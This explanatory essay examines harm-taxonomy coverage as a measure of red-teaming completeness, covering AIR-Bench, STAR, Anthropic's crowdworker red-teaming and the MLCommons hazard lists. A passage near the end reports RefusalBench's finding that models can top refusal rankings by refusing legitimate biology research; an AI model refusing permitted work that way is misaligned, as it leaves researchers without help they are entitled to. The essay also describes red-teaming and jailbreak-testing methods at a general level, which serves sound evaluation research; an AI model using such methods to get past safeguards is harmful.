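# Coverage of harm categories as a measure of how complete red-teaming is

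## What does it mean to cover a harm taxonomy?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly to find its failures before others do. The term comes from military war-gaming, where a red team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from there to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins, and then to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Someone red-teaming a chatbot writes prompts or holds conversations meant to draw out things it should not produce, such as bomb-making instructions or a racist joke.

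A safety benchmark does a similar job with a fixed set of prompts. Its makers write the prompts in advance, send the same ones to every system and publish each system's score. The system under test is a model or product, together with any filters around it. Thousands of responses are too many for people to read, so a judge, itself a model or classifier, usually decides whether each response is a failure.

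Most benchmark makers decide what their prompts should be about by starting from a harm taxonomy, an organised list of kinds of harm, often in several levels from broad to narrow. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) summarises a widely used one by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which divides six broad areas into 21 narrower harms. The "malicious uses" area, for instance, includes disinformation, fraud, help with cyberattacks and illegitimate surveillance. The categories at the lowest level are the leaves of the taxonomy. Researchers draw some taxonomies from the literature and others, such as the one used by the benchmark AIR-Bench, from law and company policy. Benchmark makers then usually write prompts for every entry. The official test set of AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, has 1,000 prompts for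 each of its 12 categories.

MLCommons calls those categories hazards. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) adopts the OECD's definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) similarly distinguishes "AI hazards", which could lead to harm, from "AI incidents", in which harm has happened. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of a swimming pool, which is a hazard. A non-swimmer drowning in it is a harm, and the risk depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be. The same output can carry very different risks in different contexts. For example, a false statement matters much more when a user wants political information than when it appears in a short story.

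Ghosh and colleagues' taxonomy classifies the content of responses. They state that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm. A tester who gets a chatbot to write a recipe for poison has found a hazard, but still does not know how many people would ask for the recipe, whether it works, or what they would do with it.

The refusal rate is the share of risky prompts that a system declines, and the violation rate is the share of its responses judged to break the benchmark's rules. Both scores are common in this field, and they need not add up to 100%, though readers often assume they do. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 risky prompts, declines 60 and answers 40, and 8 of the answers break the rules. Its refusal rate is 60% and its violation rate is 8%. The other 32 answers engaged with a risky request without breaking the rules. AILuminate's rules allow many such answers. For example,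 a chatbot may give medical or legal advice if it adds a disclaimer, and it may write a story in which a bank robber urges his accomplice on.

Red-teamers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, which has the same ambiguity. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases scores this as a successful attack, though a person might well say that it could not hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues also ran eight judges on identical outputs. For 520 responses from one model, the success rate was 1.9% according to one judge, 7.7% according to another and 5.0% according to a human annotator.

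### The coverage figure

A cell is one box of the scheme into which testers sort their test items. It can be a single category, such as fraud, or the crossing of a row and a column, such as fraud attempted through role-play. Let *K* be the number of cells, *n*ᵢ the number of test items in cell *i*, and *m* the minimum number of items a cell must hold before it counts. Cell coverage is then

*C*(*m*) = (number of cells with *n*ᵢ ≥ *m*) ÷ *K*

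An invented test set has two kinds of harm and three styles of attack, which makes six cells. The numbers are counts of prompts.

| | Plain request | Role-play | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 | 30 | 3 |
| Self-harm | 45 | 12 | 0 |

For the same test set, coverage is 83% with *m* = 1, when five of the six cells count, 67% with *m* = 10, 50% with *m* = 30, and 17% with *m* = 100, when only the first cell counts. A coverage figure published without its minimum is therefore close to meaningless, and a minimum of one gives the highest figure possible. The formula also ignores extra tests in cells that already count, so another thousand plain requests about fraud would not change any of the four percentages. Real coverage figures can be low. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack benchmarks, found that three major benchmarks together fill only 6 of 24 cells.

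The formula uses only counts of prompts, not any system's responses. A test set with 100% coverage would therefore keep that score even if a chatbot failed every prompt in it.

Testing a chatbot on self-harm, finding that it passed and establishing that it is safe are three different things, though people can easily move from one to the next without noticing. Suppose a chatbot receives the 45 plain requests about self-harm and the judge finds no violations. Whether the cell was tested depends only on the test set, not on the chatbot's responses. Whether the chatbot passed depends on its 45 responses, the judge and the pass mark the testers chose. Showing that the cell holds no failures would require knowing how the chatbot responds to every such request, in any wording, which 45 prompts cannot establish. A chatbot that fails on one request in a hundred has a better than even chance of getting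 through 45 independently chosen requests without a failure. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation system, including their own benchmark, can guarantee safety.

### Why testers began to aim for coverage

Early red-teamers of language models did not work from a harm taxonomy. In the best-documented case, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers gave them a short list of example topics and otherwise asked them to use their creativity to "make the AI behave badly", deliberately leaving "harmful" undefined. The workers produced 38,961 attacks.

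About 50 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, and some worked faster by reusing a template. It asked for an insulting term, starting with a certain letter, for a certain group, and they changed the letter and the group each time. In a sample of 1,000 transcripts that reviewers tagged by topic, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were much rarer. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. The released data also lacked a class of role-play attack that Anthropic's own staff had found to work.

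Ganguli and colleagues suggested that red-teamers could work from a taxonomy, but favoured combining it with free exploration. Reviewers had often used the tag "Other", which suggested that no fixed list of tags was likely to be comprehensive. Derczynski and colleagues later complained that the dataset followed no particular taxonomy and represented some risks with far more prompts than others.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, turned the complaint into a method. Their argument, made at Google DeepMind, is that red-teamers left to themselves drift towards attacks that are familiar or easy, that rewards for easily spotted harms make the drift worse, and that people's attacks reflect their own limited experience. Hiring more attackers costs money and may just produce more of the same attack. So they generated a separate set of instructions for each conversation, with up to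 five settings:

- the rule that the red-teamer should try to make the chatbot break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose freely but had to fix before starting
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations under these instructions. Two annotators rated each conversation, and a third arbitrated when their ratings were far apart.

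The method worked within its target area. Attacks were spread evenly across the chosen combinations of race and gender, except for a few groups for which the team could not recruit enough people. The statistical model fit the failures significantly better when it included these combinations than when it included only race and gender separately, and the chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers working from a flat list, with race and gender as separate categories, would have missed this pattern.

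The evidence that structured instructions produce broader testing overall is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests with its claim of "improved coverage of the risk surface". Weidinger and colleagues mapped samples of their conversations, of Anthropic's data and of data from a public red-teaming contest at the hacker conference DEF CON into a common space, and divided it into 20 clusters by meaning. They credit STAR with low clustering in the main text, but in a figure caption they claim only that its coverage and clustering were similar to the others'. The counts fit the caption better, since the three largest clusters hold 56% of the STAR sample, against 52% for Anthropic's and 43% for DEF CON's. STAR's large clusters were gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, which the instructions had targeted, so this concentration is hardly a failure. It shows that the method gives testers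 control over where the tests fall.

The comparison included a fourth sample, of real conversations that users had flagged because the system did something undesirable. About 30% of these fell in a cluster about advice and recommendations, which contained only 52 of STAR's nearly 4,000 conversations. Another 13% concerned software and image analysis, where STAR had none. Anthropic's crowdworkers had hardly tested either area. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since STAR's red-teamers could not upload documents and the samples came from different models. Still, three red-teaming efforts with quite different instructions had done little testing in the areas that many users complained about.

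### Coverage as ordinary practice

By 2026, researchers studying red-teaming had found that coverage was an established goal. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, with coverage, diversity and a high attack success rate as the goals. Several added that coverage has little value without diversity, because many prompts differ by only a few words. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy. That is true only if the taxonomy is comprehensive, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that their interviewees rarely asked whether it was. Most of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so practices at large AI companies may differ.

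Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 53 reused an existing taxonomy, 19 used none and 4 proposed their own. Many papers can therefore miss the same harm if a popular taxonomy omits it. Shared testing habits can also leave widespread gaps. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 tested only single exchanges of one prompt and one response, although several of them believed that longer conversations bring out failures that a single prompt does not.

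Even when the list of harms is settled, the wording of testers' instructions affects what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms at different levels of detail, then had a language model act as the red-teamer in 22,500 simulated attacks on five models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the factor of 1.31 from changing the model under attack. Naming a physical harm more precisely lowered the success rate, from 14.6% for the broad category to 12.5% for one specific harm within it, but for psychological harm the most precise wording gave the highest rate.

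These are simulations with one main attacking model and one judge, and people may respond to instructions differently. The main patterns did hold when Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a stronger attacker. They conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". Their results also suggest that, even for a prescribed harm, two teams could fill the same cell with the same number of prompts, test the same chatbot, and report different violation rates because one team's instructions said "physical harm" and the other's said "ricin".

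## Where do regulation-derived categories come from, and what do benchmarks leave out?

Every coverage figure depends on a list of harm categories, and most red-teaming papers take their list from someone else. The people who wrote the early lists relied mainly on previous research and their own sense of what is dangerous. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by a team from Stanford, Virginia Tech, the company Virtue AI and several other institutions, instead bases its taxonomy on risks that governments and AI companies had already written into their own rules. The benchmark AIR-Bench 2024 tests models against this taxonomy with 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each of the 314 narrowest categories.

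Categories derived from regulation let a regulator or company lawyer look up how a model does on a risk they already have to deal with. They also provide a firmer basis than a researcher's intuition for identifying gaps in a test set. How firm that basis is depends on what the rules require, and for many of the categories, the rules do not require a chatbot to refuse anything.

### From a policy document to a leaf

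The team first collected 24 documents. Eight came from governments: the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and its AI Act, the October 2023 US executive order on AI, and five Chinese texts on subjects such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The other 16 came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Baidu. They were terms of service, acceptable use policies and licences for models anyone can download.

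Next, the team read every document line by line, listed each risk it named, and gave the same risk the same name throughout. They did this by hand, without language models, in case a model added a risk that none of the texts contained. OpenAI's policy, for instance, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited unlicensed practice of any profession, with examples that included accounting and government services. The team recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both companies named, and accounting and government services as risks that only Google named.

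Finally, they grouped the entries from the bottom up. For example, they put the kinds of professional advice under a level-3 category called "advice in heavily regulated industries". They then combined similar level-3 categories into 16 level-2 groups, and those into four top-level groups.

| Level 1 | Level-2 groups | Level-3 categories | Level-4 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
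| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

One branch of the taxonomy starts at system and operational risks, which has two level-2 groups. One of these, operational misuses, contains the level-3 category of automated decision-making. Its leaves include creditworthiness, meaning the use of AI to decide who can get a loan. The EU, American and Chinese texts all name automated decision-making as a risk, so this branch has about as strong a legal basis as any in the taxonomy.

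Many other leaves have a weaker basis in law or policy. For privacy and discrimination, the team crossed a list of activities with a list of protected terms and made every combination a leaf. Discrimination has 20 protected characteristics, from race and religion to occupation and "predicted personality", and each appears in three leaves, for a total of 60. Privacy has 72 leaves made in the same way. Together they make up 132 of the 314 leaves, or 42%. A leaf for a particular form of discrimination by caste, for example, could exist without any law or policy mentioning it. The team argues that crossing the lists makes evaluators think about different configurations of a risk, but accepts that companies do not typically try to mitigate 72 separate kinds of privacy violation.

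### How much of the taxonomy is law?

The categories owe less to regulation than the phrase "regulation-derived" suggests. Of the 45 level-3 categories, the EU and Chinese texts each name 23. For the American order, the paper gives 20 in one place and 16 in another. The EU figure is generous because it includes recitals, which explain a law's aims but are not binding. When the team counted only the categories to which the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements, 7 remained.

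Company policies supplied much of the rest, and the team concluded that companies, taken together, name a broader range of risks than governments do. For example, company policies and academic papers discuss the promotion of self-harm, while government texts are often too general to cover it. Company policies set out what customers may not do with the product, and a company can enforce them by closing accounts as well as by training its model to refuse. A developer that releases a model for people to run on their own computers can hardly enforce such rules.

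A union of 24 documents also includes risks that almost none of them mention. Among the company policies, only Stability AI's mentioned non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's 2024 policy mentioned deterring people from taking part in elections. Disempowering workers came from the American order alone. Companies can agree on a broad category but differ on what it contains. Every set of company policies covered harassment, but no company named more than 6 of the taxonomy's 11 leaves under it.

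Some categories are in the taxonomy because one government requires them. "Disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority, comes from Chinese regulations and the policies of the two Chinese companies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes pressure on companies to suppress this content as a form of censorship, and cautions that covering more categories is not necessarily good. DeepSeek's policies covered the most categories, but it was also the only company in the study serving the EU, the United States and China, so it had three sets of rules to satisfy.

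The team also left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese start-up 01.AI, which it considered too general to add new categories. It excluded documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a developer sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for before releasing a model. These documents govern the developer's own decisions, and the team wanted prohibitions it could compare with law. That rule is sensible for a taxonomy of prohibited uses, but it means that some of the most serious risks developers have written about enter AIR 2024 only where a use policy happens to mention them.

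### What earlier benchmarks had missed

AIR-Bench checked how many of the 45 level-3 categories three earlier sets of harmful prompts covered. HarmBench had prompts for 12 of them (27%), HEx-PHI for 23 (51%) and SALAD-Bench for 32 (71%). Twenty-one of the categories, nearly half, appeared in at most one of the three sets. A developer whose model passed a well-known safety benchmark in early 2024 could therefore have learned nothing about how the model handled most of the risks in the developer's own terms of service.

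The comparison is lenient in that a benchmark gets credit for all of harassment at level 3 even if its prompts deal only with bullying. Level 3 is about as detailed as most legal texts get, which is why the team also used it to compare governments. A comparison at level 4 would have made the older benchmarks look far worse, though partly because of the 132 categories at that level that the team made by crossing lists.

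In another way, the mapping is harsh on the older benchmarks, because their makers never set out to follow these 24 documents, whereas AIR-Bench's makers wrote it to cover all 45 categories. HEx-PHI's makers took their categories from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, which probably helps explain why it covered almost twice as many as HarmBench. The mapping is therefore good evidence that earlier benchmarks omitted subjects that lawmakers and company lawyers had thought worth writing down. Only test results can show whether models behave worse on those subjects.

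Narrow lists of harms are still in use. HELM, a set of public leaderboards run at Stanford, includes a general safety benchmark, HELM Safety, alongside its AIR-Bench leaderboard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, HELM Safety combines five tests covering six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. None of the six covers privacy, political manipulation, computer security or automated decisions about people, all of which AIR 2024 includes.

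### What the scores show

AIR-Bench tested 22 models in 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89% of the prompts. Many models did poorly on requests for advice in heavily regulated industries, which they tended to answer. Results also varied within a single level-3 category such as hate speech, where models refused requests under one leaf and complied under another. This variation is the best argument for having so many leaves, since an average for hate speech would have hidden it.

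Those models are long out of date. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected the HELM leaderboard's AIR-Bench scores for eight newer ones in November 2025. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the same models' scores on HarmBench, which the institute listed separately as one of the five tests in HELM Safety.

| Model | AIR-Bench average | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights | HarmBench |
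|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
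| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Results still differed greatly between companies. Seven of the eight models did worst on system and operational risks, which include professional advice and automated decisions. The eighth, GPT-5, did best there.

The averages match a simple mean of the four groups, which gives the 38 system and operational leaves as much weight as the 145 legal ones. Weighting each group by its number of leaves would tie GPT-5 and Claude at 0.92 and raise DeepSeek R1 from 0.48 to 0.53. Neither weighting is wrong, but a 0.03 lead on this leaderboard depends on which one is used.

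The extra categories in AIR-Bench seem to have changed little about which models look safer. HarmBench, which covers 12 of the 45 categories, ranked the six models in both comparisons in almost the same order as AIR-Bench did. Only Gemini and Llama changed places, and their HarmBench scores differed by 0.01. Grok 4 averaged 0.84 on HELM Safety and only 0.40 on AIR-Bench, but the broader taxonomy probably doesn't explain this gap, because Grok 4 also scored 0.40 on HarmBench, one of the five tests in HELM Safety. Its HELM Safety average was high because all six models scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests.

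The comparison covers only six models, and the two tests differ in more than their categories, because HELM's HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Still, the other 33 categories would have added little for anyone who wanted only a ranking of these models. They were useful for comparing a model's results across types of risk. HarmBench alone could not have shown that Claude was much weaker on system and operational risks than on societal ones.

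Less public data is available for 2026. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* page lists 66 models and republishes the leaderboard's individual grades. It marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top for it to separate them well. The weaker models' 2025 scores are probably also out of date. On HarmBench, the Future of Life Institute lists a score of 0.91 for Grok 4.3, compared with 0.40 for Grok 4, and 0.68 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 0.47 for R1.

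Developers seldom publish their own AIR-Bench results. Microsoft is an exception, reporting a score of 0.88 for MAI-Thinking-1, the only model tracked on LLM Stats' *AIR-Bench* page. More broadly, Stanford HAI's annual survey (2026) found that nearly all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, while reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse.

### Is a refusal what the rule asks for?

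The Future of Life Institute values AIR-Bench because it believes the benchmark directly reflects the standards developers will have to meet. This is the main argument for any regulation-derived benchmark, but it holds much better for some categories than for others.

When a model refuses to write child sexual abuse material, it fulfills the purpose of the rules against it. Twelve of the 13 sets of company policies prohibit this material, and no legitimate customer needs a chatbot to write it. Refusal also fulfills the purpose of the Chinese security requirements for generative AI, because they list 31 risks, such as the promotion of ethnic hatred, that a provider must mitigate in the content its system generates.

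The EU's AI Act allows a bank to use AI to judge whether a customer is likely to repay a loan, but classes this use as high-risk. Those who build and use the system therefore have duties such as managing its risks, keeping records and having people oversee it. AIR-Bench scores a refusal as success in this category, so a chatbot that refuses to help a bank's programmer gets full marks without meeting any of the Act's requirements. A lender whose scoring system lacks human oversight breaks the law even if its chatbot refuses to discuss credit.

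Rules lost their conditions when they were turned into benchmark categories. The AI Act allows a practice under certain conditions, but the lowest-level category names only the practice. OpenAI's policy applied to tailored advice that no professional had reviewed, but a test prompt can't show whether a professional will review the answer. This makes the poor results on regulated advice in 2024 hard to interpret. Some of those answers may have been reckless, while others may have been general information with a disclaimer, which AILuminate accepts. Two benchmarks can therefore score the same reply about a tax return in opposite ways.

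| Subject | What the source asks for | What a refusal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Nobody may produce it | The model behaved as the rule intends |
| Creditworthiness | Lenders may use AI if they meet certain duties (EU AI Act) | Nothing about whether a lender meets them |
| Financial advice | A professional must review tailored advice (OpenAI's policy) | The model avoided the question of review |
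| Subverting state authority | Providers must suppress it (Chinese regulations) | Compliance in China, and perhaps censorship elsewhere |

Companies do not treat all regulations on AI as rules about model output. China's measures on generative AI list its use in medical information and psychological counselling as a risk. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered over 90% of the categories in those measures, but had no prohibition matching this one. Instead, their terms included a disclaimer that users bear the risk of relying on the service. A refusal rate would not detect this disclaimer, even if it is a poor way to protect patients.

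AIR-Bench is less crude than a simple count of refusals. It allows intermediate grades, and LLM Stats describes the judge's instructions, which differ by category, as rewarding safe engagement and penalising unsafe answers. A careful reply about credit scoring that insisted on human review might earn partial marks. But the published score combines all the grades, and the Future of Life Institute presents it as the percentage of requests that a model appropriately refused. GPT-5 could therefore have scored 0.98 on system and operational risks either by handling delicate requests well or by declining to help banks.

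In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) examined how leading models respond to biological research prompts, and they argue that refusal rate ranks the models in the wrong order. Biologists have legitimate reasons to ask about many things that sound dangerous, so a model can top a refusal ranking by refusing to help them with legitimate work. The distortion may not be as large for loans or legal advice, but in any category where legitimate users make many of the requests, a high refusal rate partly measures unhelpfulness.

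A simple fix would be for benchmark makers to label each leaf according to whether its source forbids the output or attaches conditions to the use, and to report results for the two groups separately. For a conditional leaf, the judge would check whether the answer respected the condition. A plain refusal would then count as success on fewer leaves. The claim about the number of legal risks tested would be less impressive, but the benchmark would reflect the law much more closely.

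### The rules have changed since 2024

The team called the taxonomy a work in progress and said they intended to update it as laws and policies changed, and both have changed a good deal since.

President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025. Of the company policies and regulations in the study, only that order covered the category of disempowering workers in 2024. The category's four leaves include worsening job quality and encouraging undue surveillance of workers. A model can still earn marks for refusing requests in this category, although the category's only legal source has been revoked. Undue surveillance of workers is just as harmful without the order, so a benchmark maker might well keep the category, but its basis would then be ethical, as it was for the older taxonomies.

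Company policies also changed. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on military uses by the time the team did its work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans between 2024 and 2026, and that all four companies now seek defence partnerships. OpenAI's change did not shrink the taxonomy, because the team included both its 2023 and 2024 policies. A list that combines documents keeps everything any of them prohibited unless someone removes it.

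The newer laws would be difficult to add to the taxonomy. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted after the taxonomy, commits its signatories not to store or analyse outside evaluators' test data without permission. A 2025 Chinese standard requires providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public and to embed identifying data in the files. These are all duties on companies, and prompting a model is a poor way to check them. It can't show whether a developer has published its report, and a model's refusal to write an article doesn't show whether the provider would have labelled it. If the next version of the taxonomy followed current law faithfully,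 prompts would be unable to test more of it.

There is no sign of an updated version of AIR-Bench. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still described it as 5,694 tests in 314 categories. Stanford AIMS counts 7,723 items in its copy of the data, but under the same 2024 title. New models are therefore still scored on alignment with "emerging" regulation using documents collected by mid-2024, one of which has since been revoked.

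## How did MLCommons change its hazard list between v0.5 and v1.0?

Unlike AIR-Bench's makers, MLCommons has revised its list of hazard categories, and comparing the two versions shows how editing a taxonomy affects a coverage figure. MLCommons set up a safety working group at the end of 2023, and the group released a trial version of its benchmark in April 2024. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe that version in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. It defined 13 hazard categories and had prompts for seven of them. AILuminate v1.0, whose launch AIwire reported in *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), followed that December with 12 categories and prompts for all of them.

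Coverage therefore seems to have risen from 54% to 100% in eight months. Much of the gain is real, since v1.0 tests several subjects that v0.5 listed but did not test. But MLCommons also merged two categories and redrew others, so the two percentages are shares of different lists.

### The trial list

A small group wrote the v0.5 list over ten weeks. They interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than 50 sets of test prompts. A hazard qualified for the list if countries widely treat it as a crime, or if it poses an especially serious risk to society or to individuals. Nearly all of the 17 taxonomies the team compared in detail had categories that v0.5 lacked, such as profanity and misinformation. The team promised to review these for the next version, but neither profanity nor misinformation became a category in v1.0.

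The seven tested categories were mostly crimes, along with hate and self-harm. Vidgen and colleagues attributed the absence of the other six to feasibility. One likely difficulty is that assessing four of the six requires facts outside the response. An evaluator has to know whether an answer is true to decide whether it is defamatory, and election information, private data and copyrighted text raise similar problems.

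The team made the prompts by combining short phrases, such as "make a bomb", with 32 templates. In one template, the user asks how to do what the phrase describes. In another, the user asks whether it is a good idea, and in a third, the user says they once did it.

| Category tested in v0.5 | Phrases | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100 | 27,250 |
| Violent crimes | 105 | 5,110 |
| Non-violent crimes | 120 | 2,530 |
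| Indiscriminate weapons | 110 | 2,290 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 100 | 2,050 |
| Sex-related crimes | 100 | 2,050 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 90 | 1,810 |
| Total | 725 | 43,090 |

The hate category has 63% of the prompts but only 14% of the phrases, because the templates swapped in the names of different protected groups. Anthropic's crowdworkers had done much the same by hand.

The team wrote each prompt to fit exactly one category, to avoid counting the same failure twice. They admit that this left gaps between categories. For example, much of the danger from chemical and biological weapons comes from terrorists, but v0.5 has no weapons prompts that involve terrorism. The team also left out specialised vocabulary so they could safely publish every prompt, and this omission made the test easier to pass. Vidgen and colleagues told readers not to use v0.5 to assess the safety of any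 system, and anonymised the 13 models they tested.

### What happened to each category

No category got a new name, unless one counts the hyphen that "non-violent" lost. Several changed their contents.

| v0.5 category | Tested in v0.5? | v1.0 group | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Yes | Physical | Kept; examples now include kidnapping and animal abuse |
| Sex-related crimes | Yes | Physical | Kept; prostitution and indecent exposure left the examples |
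| Child sexual exploitation | Yes | Physical | Kept |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Yes | Physical | Kept |
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | Physical | Kept; dangerous challenges and hoaxes left the examples |
| Non-violent crimes | Yes | Nonphysical | Kept; examples now include hacking, threats and psychological abuse |
| Hate | Yes | Nonphysical | Narrowed |
| Privacy | No | Nonphysical | Newly tested, with almost the same definition |
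| Intellectual property | No | Nonphysical | Newly tested; no longer mentions encouraging others to infringe |
| Defamation | No | Nonphysical | Newly tested; limited to living people |
| Sexual content | No | Contextual | Newly tested; narrowed to pornography and erotic chat |
| Specialised advice | No | Contextual | Newly tested; redefined |
| Elections | No | Contextual | Merged into specialised advice and redefined |

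The three groups are new in v1.0. Physical hazards can lead to someone being injured. Nonphysical hazards are unlikely to injure anyone but can help criminals or do other damage. The sorting is rough. Arson and illegal gun-making count as nonphysical because they fall under nonviolent crimes. Contextual hazards are harmful only in some settings. Erotic chat may be a selling point in one product but unacceptable in an app for children.

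Ghosh and colleagues explain that the physical and nonphysical hazards are meant as a minimum for every model in every region, while anyone applying the standard may leave out a contextual hazard. But MLCommons requires anyone taking the official test to run all the prompts, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, so contextual hazards can't be left out of a published grade.

The hate category kept its name but became narrower. In v0.5 it included violence against protected groups, up to genocide, and excluding them from social, political or economic life. In v1.0, genocide and hate-motivated attacks fall under violent crimes, and other hate-motivated crimes under nonviolent crimes. An answer now violates the hate rule only if it demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race or religion. A politely worded argument for keeping a religious minority out of a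 profession was clearly within v0.5's hate category, but has no obvious place in v1.0. A system's hate scores under the two versions would not be comparable, even with the same prompts.

Vidgen and colleagues had announced one of the other moves in advance, a plan to put unintentional self-harm under specialised advice. In v1.0, a chatbot breaks that category's rules if it calls a dangerous activity categorically safe. The rules still allow it to encourage smoking or extreme sports, because the user isn't trying to get hurt.

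The new definition of defamation has a small gap, in that it doesn't classify damaging falsehoods about people who died less than 25 years ago. Such a falsehood is unacceptable if its subject is alive, and acceptable if the subject is fictional or has been dead for at least 25 years.

### Elections and the disclaimer rule

The standard for an acceptable answer changed most for specialised advice. The short description in v0.5 covered any response containing specialised financial, medical or legal advice. In v1.0 such advice is acceptable with a disclaimer, and only "unqualified advice" is a violation.

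MLCommons then applied the disclaimer rule to elections, where v0.5 had been concerned with something else. The v0.5 category was for "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes". Under v1.0, annotators check whether an answer gives electoral advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". A link to an authoritative source also makes the answer acceptable. The two definitions give different verdicts on a chatbot that tells a voter when the polls close:

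| The chatbot's answer | v0.5 definition | v1.0 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Right time, no disclaimer | Acceptable | Violation |
| Right time, with disclaimer | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Wrong time, no disclaimer | Violation | Violation |
| Wrong time, with disclaimer | Violation | Acceptable |

Ghosh and colleagues refer readers to a separate standards document for the history of the taxonomy, but the new rule has a clear practical advantage. A judge can find a disclaimer in the text, whereas checking a polling time means looking up a fact that varies from place to place. The rule made elections testable, but it doesn't test for misinformation, the harm that had put them on the list. Vidgen and colleagues had given election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society. A disclaimer does give voters a reason to check what they have read, so the test has some value, but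 a good grade in this category is no evidence that a chatbot gets election facts right.

Elections also get fewer prompts than the 1,000 that a separate category would have received. They are now part of specialised advice, which has 1,000 prompts in the official test and covers four subjects. If MLCommons' suppliers divided those prompts evenly, about 250 would be about elections.

### How v1.0 tests and grades a system

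Vidgen and colleagues had conceded that their templates produced many prompts with little variety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts that v0.5's makers had listed "issues" that could give people a false sense of safety, along with "fixes" where they had any. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked through these issues for v1.0 and found many other problems. One failure mode that MLCommons recorded was increasing the number of prompts by making small changes to the same few originals.

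For v1.0, MLCommons hired three suppliers and required them to write novel prompts. They could write variants, provided these were not essentially the same prompt. This produced 24,000 English prompts, which MLCommons divided at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts and 1,000 per category. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, and MLCommons has published 10% of it to show what the test involves. MLCommons uses the official set for grading and keeps it secret so that nobody can train a model to pass it.

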